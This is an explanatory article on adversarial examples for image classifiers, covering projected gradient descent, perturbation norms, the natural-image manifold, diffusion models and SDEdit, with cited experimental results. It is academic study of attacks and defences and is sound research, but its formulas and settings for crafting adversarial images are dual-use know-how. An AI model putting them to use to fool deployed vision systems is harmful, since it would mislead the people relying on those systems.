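# Diffusion-guided adversarial examples and how they differ from PGD noise

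## Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and diffusion models

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier mislabel it, although its correct label has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. For example, after a faint layer of noise is added to a picture of a dog, a person still sees a dog, but an image-recognition network returns an unrelated label. The standard way to make such noise is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels and limits how far each may change, but uses no information about what photographs look like. More recently, researchers have used diffusion models, a family of image generators, to make alterations that look like part of the picture.

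### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one score per class. The usual version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it returns 1,000 scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Image files store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, but networks usually work with the values divided by 255, which is why papers on adversarial attacks contain fractions such as 16/255.

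The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one image. It is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

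To do this efficiently, the attacker needs the input gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers that gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass through the network. This requires the network's weights, which an attacker with white-box access has. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or build adversarial images against a different classifier and hope they also work on the target.

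An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

### Norms and budgets

An adversarial example must keep the original image's correct label, which rules out pasting in a photograph of something else. Nobody has a formula for whether the correct label has changed, so researchers instead limit the distance between the altered image and the original. The perturbation δ is the list of differences between the two images. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference, and its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker may use.

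The two norms rank changes very differently. If one value out of 150,528 changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, its maximum, and the ℓ2 norm is also 1. If every value changes by 16/255, the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.063, but the ℓ2 norm is about 24. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits how much any value can change, but not how many values can change.

PGD in its present form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They used the ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for what people perceive as similar, but did not claim it was a good one, and they called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. Diffusion-guided attacks can be read as one attempt to develop such a notion.

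### Projected gradient descent, one pixel at a time

Let x be the original image, y its correct label, xⁱ the image after i rounds of the attack, and L the loss. One round of the ℓ∞ version of PGD is

xⁱ⁺¹ = Π( xⁱ + η · sign(∇L(xⁱ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the input gradient, sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0, and η is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. The method is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. With a single round and η = ε, it is the older fast gradient sign method.

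Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) ran PGD for ten rounds with a budget of ε = 16/255 and a step size of η = 2/255 in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, the paper that introduced Diff-PGD. If a pixel value starts at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale and its gradient entry stays positive throughout, the value rises by 2 each round and reaches 136, the edge of the budget, after eight rounds. In each of the last two rounds, the step takes it to 138 and the projection brings it back to 136. If the gradient entry changes sign along the way, the value moves back down, so six steps up and four down leave it at 124.

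The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far in each round as one that affects it strongly. A patch of empty sky can therefore take on as much noise as the dog. The update also has no term that ties a pixel to its neighbours, so with this budget one value may end 16 levels above its original while the next ends 16 levels below.

Many implementations start PGD from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original image. To study how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), then compared the final losses. The losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the perturbations were far apart and at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. The researchers took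 this as evidence for the conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD does not select perturbations for appearance, and its starting point determines which one it finds. If a single budget holds many different perturbations that do nearly equal damage, an attacker may be able to choose a more natural-looking one with little loss of strength.

### "Unconstrained" and "unrestricted"

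PGD is mathematically constrained, since the projection enforces the budget in every round. Writers who call its noise "unconstrained" mean that nothing in the procedure favours images that could be real photographs. An "unrestricted" attack, by contrast, drops the norm bound and usually replaces it with another requirement.

The attacks that Xue and colleagues group as "semantic" are of this second kind. Some shift an image's colours, some rotate it or change its brightness, and others use a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a scene and can pass gradients back to the scene's properties. Repainting a red car blue changes many pixel values by far more than 16/255, yet the result may still look like an ordinary photograph of a car. PGD noise stays within 16/255 but can leave visible grain. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural look. Unrestricted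 attacks can also look unnatural, and Xue and colleagues fault the semantic attacks for colour jitter and distortion.

### Diffusion models

A method that requires an image to look natural needs a computable description of natural images. Researchers often picture these images as a thin region, called the natural-image manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and approximate this region with a generative model. A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve.

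Its forward process destroys an image in T small steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little fresh noise, in an amount that a fixed schedule β₁, …, β_T sets. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so there is no need to run the steps one after another. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, give the shortcut from a clean image x₀ to its noisy version at step t:

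xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Here z is a fresh sample of standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. Subscripts indicate diffusion steps, while the superscripts above indicated rounds of PGD. Early in the process ᾱₜ is close to 1. When ᾱₜ is 0.99, the image has a weight of 0.995 and the noise a weight of 0.1, and the noise begins to hide fine texture. When it is 0.5, both weights are 0.71. By the last step ᾱₜ is nearly zero and almost nothing of the image remains.

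Training the denoiser requires no labels. The procedure takes an image from the training set, picks a step t at random, adds the corresponding noise, and gives the network the noisy image and t. The network outputs an estimate ẑ of the noise, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Where noise has wiped out the detail, a good estimate depends on regularities among the training images, such as how fur lies, how edges continue, and how light falls off across a wall. The trained denoiser stores these regularities, and a diffusion-guided attack uses them.

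Generation runs the other way. Rearranging the formula turns an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ẑ ) / √ᾱₜ

When the noise is heavy, this estimate is poor, typically a blur, so the reverse process moves only one step toward it, from xₜ to xₜ₋₁, adds back a small amount of new noise, and applies the denoiser again. Repeating this from pure noise at step T down to step zero produces a new image. SDEdit starts partway instead, from a real photograph with some noise added. It is the central operation in Diff-PGD, and defenders use much the same operation, called purification, to clean suspect images before classifying them.

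Running every step is slow, since T is often 1,000 and each step means a full pass through a large network. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) are a way to take fewer steps with the same trained denoiser. In its deterministic form, DDIM computes x̂₀ and ẑ at step t and then recombines them with the weights of some much earlier step s:

xₛ = √ᾱₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₛ) · ẑ

Xue and colleagues give the example of cutting 1,000 steps to 40, so that each new step covers 25 of the original ones. Using fewer steps matters more to an attacker than to someone who only generates images, because an attacker who needs a gradient through the denoiser must ordinarily store every step's intermediate results in memory.

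### How classifiers fare under PGD today

The main defence, adversarial training, runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as finding the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the inner maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget.

Without that defence, image classifiers still lose nearly all their accuracy under attack. Yagoda and colleagues found that the accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.88% on clean images to 0.27% under a twenty-step PGD attack. They do not state the budget and, oddly, the same network kept 52.04% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Several other classifiers scored as well under the ten-step attack as on clean images, or slightly better, which suggests that it was barely working.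 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows a similar drop. It ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, which the paper *RobustBench* describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard falls from 94.78% to zero.

Adversarially trained classifiers do far better but still fail often. The most recent ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four leading robust classifiers on 1,000 validation images. The table shows the strongest and weakest of the four beside the CIFAR-10 results.

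| Classifier | Images | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard training (Yagoda and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 97.88% | 0.27% (20 steps) | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training (RobustBench) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | – | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training (RobustBench) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |
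| ResNet-101, adversarial training (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 46.5% (100 steps) | 42.2% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 63.9% (100 steps) | 62.3% |

AutoAttack succeeds on about 22% of the images that Swin-L otherwise classifies correctly, and about 41% for ResNet-101. Both figures are for a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one Xue and colleagues used, and a larger budget can only give the attacker more options. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The network that Mądry and colleagues released has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, compared with 73.71% for the leader, according to an undated copy of the leaderboard whose newest entries are from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench entry reaches 42.66%.

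Ordinary training generally gives no protection, but earlier work found that networks become somewhat robust to PGD if training continues long after their accuracy on new images has levelled off. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) builds on those findings. The image experiments use small data sets and sometimes small budgets. For one MNIST network, the budget was 0.03, a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues allowed on the same digits.

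All of these accuracies were measured on noise inside a norm bound, and they do not carry over to other kinds of image. Reznik and colleagues also used a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two candidate labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images built around its own disagreements. This result is less informative than it seems, because when two classifiers choose different labels from the two options, exactly one must match the person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

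## What it means for an image to stay on the natural-image manifold

Researchers who study adversarial examples use the phrase "natural-image manifold" in at least four senses: a thin surface in pixel space, a region of high probability, the set of images that one generator can make, and whatever people would accept as a photograph. An image can be on the manifold in one sense and off it in another, so the claim that an attack "stays on the manifold" means little without a specified sense and test.

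### Surface, density, generator and human judgement

In geometry, a manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, like the surface of a globe. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, models natural images as such a surface, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. It splits each small change to an image into a tangent part, which runs along the surface, and a normal part, which points straight out of it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated roughly 20 dimensions for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, which have 3,072 pixel values each. Their method compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, so 20 is a lower bound.

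A probability density assigns every possible image a number that is high where natural images are common. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) defines the manifold as all points whose density reaches a chosen threshold. This definition is more practical than a thin surface because once a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise, every point in pixel space has some density, and a thin surface no longer separates likely images from unlikely ones. The high-density region generally has as many dimensions as pixel space, and its size depends on the threshold. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so a trained model has to estimate it.

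*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifold as the set of all images G(z) that a generator G can produce from a latent code z, a short list of k numbers. This is the most exact of the definitions, but it describes the generator as much as the photographs. The set has at most k dimensions, and encoding and decoding a real photograph loses fine texture, so most real photographs are not exactly in it. The paper's attack avoids this loss by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph. The result looks better than the generator's reconstruction, but it is generally not one of the generator's outputs.

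No formula captures human judgement of whether an image looks natural, so researchers have to ask people. Some papers use even looser stand-ins for the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes poor transfer between classifiers to the off-manifold part of ordinary perturbations, and uses resizing or fewer brightness levels to suppress that part. Both operations remove faint grain, but neither uses any information about what photographs look like.

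### A blurred photograph, an impossible object and a noisy sensor

The four senses disagree most on unusual images.

| Image | Thin surface | High density | One generator's outputs | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | Disputed | On, often more so than a sharp one | Often close | On, as a poor photograph |
| Realistic picture of an impossible object | Depends on which pictures define the surface | Depends mostly on texture and detail | On, if the generator made it | Looks like a photograph of something that cannot exist |
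| Photograph with sensor noise | Slightly off | Often off | Off | On |

*DRIFT* groups strong defocus blur with pixelation and other edits that move an image mainly perpendicular to the surface, so it treats a badly blurred image as off the surface. That is a modelling assumption, and a surface fitted to everything people photograph would include many out-of-focus pictures. Density models, by contrast, assign high likelihood to blurry images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), a search for the images that diffusion models rate most likely produced blurry and cartoon-like pictures, although the training sets contained no cartoons. On a set of face photographs, log-density had a 97% correlation with the image's information content, measured by compressed file size. High density in these models thus largely means little detail, and an attack could raise an image's density by smoothing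 it.

A photorealistic picture of a snail with a teapot for a shell shows an impossible object. It lies off a manifold made only of real photographs, because nobody could photograph such a snail, though every small patch of the picture may look real. If density follows file size here too, the density a model assigns to the picture will depend mainly on how detailed the snail is. A broad image generator may well be able to make the picture, but a generator of faces cannot.

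Sensor noise is the small random error that a camera adds to each pixel. If the surface has 20 dimensions out of 3,072, a random change has on average only 20/3,072 of its squared length along the surface, or about 0.7%. Nearly all of the change points off the surface, even when people cannot see it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) measured how similar noise affects density using PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the predictions to get the probability of the whole image. The paper reports this in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the number of pixel values, so a higher figure means a less likely image. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0. Only 175 of 10,000 exceed 4.5, but 9,874 do after random noise of up to 8 levels is added to each value. An increase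 of 1.5 bits per dimension makes an image with 3,072 values 2 to the power 4,608 times less likely. The added noise is probably stronger than what remains in a daylight photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but people still recognise the picture easily.

### Why PGD should leave the surface

The usual argument concerns the thin surface and has three premises:

1. Training data determine a classifier's outputs only on the surface and close to it.
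2. At a typical natural image, the input gradient has large components that point away from the surface.
3. PGD moves the image in the direction of those components.

Together they imply that PGD takes the image off the surface.

Salvatore and colleagues and Song and colleagues both support the claim about training data. Salvatore and colleagues started from images of random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the probability of one class until it passed 0.9. They then estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently places in that class, using the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the variation. The ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of the same class. The starting noise already varies in every direction,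 so the method favours high figures. Even so, the result shows that images the network confidently classifies as cats exist across pixel space, far from any real image of a cat. With CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the set for a string of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Song and colleagues took a network that scores 92.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 87.3% on noisy ones, and changed it to return a random label whenever PixelCNN gives an image 4.5 bits per dimension or more. By their calculation, the new classifier scores about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on clean images, so high accuracy on clean images does not by itself determine how a classifier behaves on noisy ones.

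For the direction of the gradient, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a short derivation. Suppose the loss L is constant on the part of the surface around an image x, as it nearly would be if the classifier were right and confident there. For any other image x′ on that part,

0 = L(x′) − L(x) = ⟨∇L(c), x′ − x⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and c is some point on the straight line between x and x′. The second equality is the mean value theorem. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x becomes tangent to the surface and ∇L(c) becomes ∇L(x). The gradient at x is therefore perpendicular to every tangent direction. Unless it is zero, it points straight out of the surface.

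The derivation does not show that the gradient is large, and it assumes that the loss is constant along the surface, which rules out nearby classifier errors there. Where such errors exist, the loss also rises along the surface, and the gradient can have a component tangent to it. PGD therefore tends to leave the surface but does not always have to.

PGD tends to push images off the natural-image manifold. Using only the gradient's sign strengthens this tendency, because thousands of weak components pointing off the manifold can then add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

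### A worked case with 101 coordinates

Suppose each data point has 101 coordinates. The coordinate u varies, and its sign is the correct label. The other 100, v₁ to v₁₀₀, are zero in all the data, like the pixels at the edge of a scanned digit that are always black. The classifier predicts the sign of

s = u + 0.1 · (v₁ + … + v₁₀₀)

On the data, s equals u, so the classifier makes no errors. Training does not remove the weights of 0.1, because gradient descent changes each weight in a linear classifier in proportion to the value of its coordinate. A weight on a coordinate that is always zero therefore keeps its random starting value unless training also penalizes large weights.

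A point with u = 1 has a score of 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower every coordinate by ε, which reduces the score by ε through u and by 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε through the other coordinates. The score therefore falls by 11ε and reaches zero at ε = 1/11, or about 0.09. At that point u is still about 0.91 and the correct label is still positive, so a slightly larger budget gives an adversarial example. An attacker who must stay on the line of data can only change u. The prediction then flips at ε = 1, when u passes zero, but the correct label flips there too, so no on-manifold adversarial example exists.

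The choice of norm affects how far the attack moves off the data. In the ℓ∞ attack, the 100 unused coordinates account for 99% of the perturbation's squared length. The shortest successful ℓ2 perturbation has length 1/√2, about 0.71, and half of its squared length lies along u. Resetting the unused coordinates to zero undoes most of the ℓ∞ attack and restores the score to 0.91. Adding noise to a photograph and then denoising it does approximately the same thing.

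If the classifier now has a real flaw and predicts "positive" only when s exceeds 0.2, it mislabels every data point with u between 0 and 0.2. An attacker can then move a point from u = 0.30 to u = 0.19 without leaving the line. This adversarial example exists only because the classifier was already wrong about some of the data. Similarly, an on-manifold adversarial photograph is itself a natural image whose correct label hasn't changed, so the classifier could have made the same mistake on an ordinary test image. *NatADiff* (2025), a paper on a diffusion-based attack, links such natural errors to classifiers' reliance on misleading contextual cues. An attack that stays on the manifold must find errors of this kind, so its success rate depends on how many the classifier makes.

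### Distances from a known surface

To test whether regular attacks leave the surface, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a data set whose surface they knew. It contains 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A differentiable program makes each image from its typeface, letter and transformation, so they could search for the point on the surface closest to any image. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female). They trained a generator for each class in these three data sets. To measure distances on EMNIST, they approximated the surface near an image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

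The regular attack was a version of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, a large budget that suits simple black-and-white images. For the on-manifold attack, the researchers changed the latent code instead of the pixels. They chose a shift ζ of at most 0.3 in each entry to maximise the classifier's loss on the decoded image. Using a separate generator for each class was meant to keep the correct label unchanged.

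For 4,377 regular adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST, the distance from each example to the manifold was almost the same as the length of its perturbation. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. The perturbations therefore left the manifold at close to a right angle.

This confirms that regular attacks leave the surface, but it is weaker evidence about why, because random noise would also leave at nearly a right angle. On FONTS, the search for the nearest point varied only six transformation parameters in a space of 784 pixel values, so a random direction would have less than 1% of its squared length along the surface. On EMNIST the share would be about 6%, which would still put the image at a distance from the surface of 97% of the perturbation's length. The measurement shows that the perturbations are about as unrelated to the data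 as noise is, but not that PGD selects the outward direction.

The stronger evidence comes from varying the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. On FONTS and EMNIST, more data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but hardly changed the success rate of the regular attack. The 101-coordinate case behaves the same way, since more data along u would correct a misplaced threshold but not change the weights on the unused coordinates. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on new images, most clearly on FONTS, where the researchers had the true surface.

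The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were not close enough to real mistakes. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples did not look very realistic, even at 56 by 48 pixels. They were on the manifold only in the sense that the generator could make them.

### Likelihoods under PixelCNN

Song and colleagues tested the density sense on CIFAR-10. They attacked a network with five methods, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most 8 levels: random noise, the fast gradient sign method, a basic form of PGD, and two attacks that search for small perturbations, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They ranked each resulting image's PixelCNN likelihood among those of N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Images from the same distribution as the training set should have p-values spread evenly between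 0 and 1.

Clean test images had nearly uniform p-values under PixelCNN. Perturbed images had mostly low p-values, especially those made with random noise, the fast gradient sign method or PGD, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images stood out less. PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the classifier, so the result supports the claim that standard adversarial examples have low density.

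However, low density does not explain why adversarial images fool the classifier. Random noise lowered the likelihood of nearly every image but reduced the network's accuracy by less than five percentage points, while PGD with the same budget reduced it to zero. PixelCNN also detected changes that lower an image's probability more readily than changes that raise it, so an attack that smooths an image could pass the test.

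PixelDefend is a purification defence. It replaces the image's values one at a time with the most probable value within 16 levels, before the image reaches an unmodified classifier. Song and colleagues reported 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence. They also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, but failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a better attack on the combination, which reduced accuracy to 9% at a nearly identical budget of 0.031. An image can therefore be misclassified even after a step designed to raise its likelihood.

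### Errors on the surface itself

Both sets of experiments support the view that standard adversarial examples are off the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests whether they have to be. Its data, often called the "adversarial spheres", are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

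Another version of PGD used a different projection, rescaling the point to its original radius after each step, so every point it visited was on the data surface and kept its true label. It still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors too rare to appear in 20 million samples can be this close to a typical point because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls the pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of this sphere and the errors form a cap around one pole, the arrangement that puts them farthest from other points on average. To cover 1% of the sphere,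 the cap must extend down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, so a typical point is about 0.1 away from an error. The paper's theorem generalises this result. For any classifier with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

This is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples exist only off the data surface. It is consistent with Stutz and colleagues, who also found on-manifold examples and identified them with test errors, but it shows that the test error can be too small to measure. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on a million points, and it too made no errors on 20 million samples. The network's decision boundary could be written down exactly. Although 325 of the boundary's 500 coefficients were wrong, the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

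It is doubtful how far this applies to photographs. The sphere is a 499-dimensional surface, and the attack found no errors when n was below 100. If natural images of one class have only about 20 dimensions, they are well below the range where it found errors, though that estimate is a lower bound and photographs do not lie on a sphere. The geometry of MNIST digits also does not force errors to be as close as they are for a real network. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, whereas a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

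*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for more realistic images. The assumptions behind theorems of this type fail for these images because each class occupies a small, localised part of pixel space, but vulnerability still grew with resolution. On one data set, the average squared size of a successful untargeted perturbation fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, and on a set of food pictures it fell five- to sixfold. One possible explanation, based on the 101-coordinate case, is that higher resolution adds many pixel values but comparatively little new content. This is much like adding unused coordinates, each of which lowers the ε an attacker needs.

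### Tests from 2026

*GeoDetect* (2026) tests the off-manifold claim on CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to represent images, instead of on pixels. In its theoretical model, the optimal attack multiplies the part of the embedding along each direction by λ/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the variance of clean data along that direction and λ is a positive constant. This shrinks the embedding most along directions where clean images vary a lot and leaves it nearly unchanged where they vary little. Measurements on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, agreed with the model: adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in the directions where clean images vary least. This evidence about embeddings does not establish that the pixels fail to look like a photograph, since an image may have a strange embedding because CLIP handles it badly.

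In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested whether guided diffusion samples stay on the data manifold. They generated data close to two crossing lines in spaces of up to 512 dimensions, trained small diffusion models on this data, and used a classifier's gradient to push samples toward a class during denoising. A sample counted as on-manifold if its distance from its line was within the 95th percentile for real data. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples met this criterion when the network predicted the clean data, but only 0.5% did when it predicted the noise, as standard denoisers do.

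The difference arises because converting predicted noise into an estimate of the clean image requires dividing by the image's weight, which is small at heavy noise levels. This magnifies any prediction error, so the classifier's gradient is computed on a poor estimate. The experiment used strong guidance and very small networks. The gap was much narrower with full-size ImageNet models steered toward bird species. At the same classifier accuracy of about 26.6%, the model that predicts clean images had a Fréchet inception distance of 32.9, compared with 38.1 for the model that predicts noise. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. The two models also differ in architecture, so the prediction target may not account for the whole gap.

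## SDEdit: adding noise and denoising to make an image look natural

SDEdit, short for stochastic differential editing, makes a rough or damaged picture more realistic by adding noise to it and then removing the noise with a diffusion model. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) designed it for people who paint a few coloured strokes, or paste part of one photograph into another, and want a plausible photograph back. It needs no training beyond the diffusion model's own. It tends to remove whatever was rare in that model's training images, and it has no component that recognises strokes, pasted patches or adversarial noise.

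### The procedure

SDEdit takes an image x and an edit depth K between 0 and T, the number of steps in the full diffusion process. It adds all the noise for step K at once, using the forward formula for xₜ with t = K. It then runs the ordinary reverse process from step K down to step 0, as if the model had produced the noisy image while generating an image from scratch. The input comes back unchanged if K = 0, while almost nothing of it remains if K = T, so the output is a random image.

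Meng and colleagues give the depth as a fraction t₀ of the whole process, so their t₀ = 0.5 corresponds to K = 500 when T is 1,000. (In their pseudocode the letter K counts something else, the number of times the whole cycle repeats.)

A variant of SDEdit protects chosen pixels. After each denoising step, it replaces them with the original pixels plus noise at the current level, so that they are always as noisy as the region being repaired. The noise falls to zero by the end, so the protected pixels return exactly to their original values.

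### Realism against faithfulness

To measure the effect of depth, Meng and colleagues made artificial stroke paintings from photographs of churches by smoothing each photograph with a wide median filter and reducing it to six colours. They then ran SDEdit on the paintings at eleven depths between t₀ = 0.01 and t₀ = 1. They measured realism with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real pictures. They measured faithfulness with the squared ℓ2 distance between the output and the painting. Deeper edits were more realistic but further from the painting, and the best compromise was at t₀ between 0.3 and 0.6.

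The output is also more realistic when the input starts closer to a photograph. Raising the number of colours in the paintings from 3 to 50 lowered the outputs' KID from 0.0233 to 0.0126, while the distance between painting and output hardly changed (36.0 and 37.4).

Paid workers also compared SDEdit's bedrooms with those of four methods based on generative adversarial networks, and judged SDEdit's more realistic in 80% to 98% of comparisons. On faces with pasted-in hair or glasses, SDEdit won only 44% of comparisons with one of the older methods. None of these comparisons included a real photograph, and the instructions stated that all the images were fake. The study therefore shows that SDEdit beat the rival methods of its time at most of these tasks, but not that its images could pass for photographs.

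An adversarial example made with PGD is much closer to a photograph than a stroke painting is, so a shallower edit may be enough. Xue and colleagues recommend a depth of 0.1 to 0.3 of the full process for their attack. Their main experiments use an even shallower edit of three steps in a 50-step DDIM schedule, which is about step 60 of 1,000.

### The denoiser as an average

Training minimises the denoiser's squared error, and this determines what a perfect denoiser would return. Many clean images x₀ could have produced a given noisy image xₜ. Let m be their average, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ, which statisticians write as E[x₀ | xₜ]. For any guess g, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

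E‖x₀ − g‖² = ‖g − m‖² + E‖x₀ − m‖²

The second part does not depend on g, and the first is zero when g = m, so the best guess is the average clean image given the noisy one. A denoiser that predicts the noise instead leads to the same guess, because for a known xₜ the clean estimate can be calculated from the noise estimate, and vice versa.

Suppose that images have a single pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, and that only two values, −0.5 and 0.5, occur in nature, equally often. The average then works out as

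E[x₀ | xₜ] = 0.5 · tanh( 0.5 · √ᾱₜ · xₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) )

An input of 0.6 is slightly unnatural. At step 60 of a common noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.96. If the noise happens to be near zero, xₜ is 0.59 and the formula gives 0.500, so the denoiser moves the pixel to the nearest natural value. At step 500, ᾱ is about 0.08 and the same calculation gives 0.013, which is close to the midpoint between the two natural values and is a grey that never occurs. In a photograph, the corresponding result is a blur.

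### Tweedie's formula

A result from statistics called Tweedie's formula connects this average to probability density. Lee and Lee give a short derivation. The density pₜ of noisy images is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on √ᾱₜ · x₀ for each clean image x₀. The log density of one such Gaussian has the gradient (√ᾱₜ · x₀ − xₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ). For the whole mixture, the gradient is the average of these over the clean images that could have produced xₜ:

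∇log pₜ(xₜ) = ( √ᾱₜ · E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Solving for the average gives

E[x₀ | xₜ] = ( xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇log pₜ(xₜ) ) / √ᾱₜ

The left side is the output of a perfect denoiser. The right side is the noisy image moved a step in the direction that increases log density fastest, then rescaled to undo the shrinking. A network trained only to remove noise therefore also indicates the direction of more likely images.

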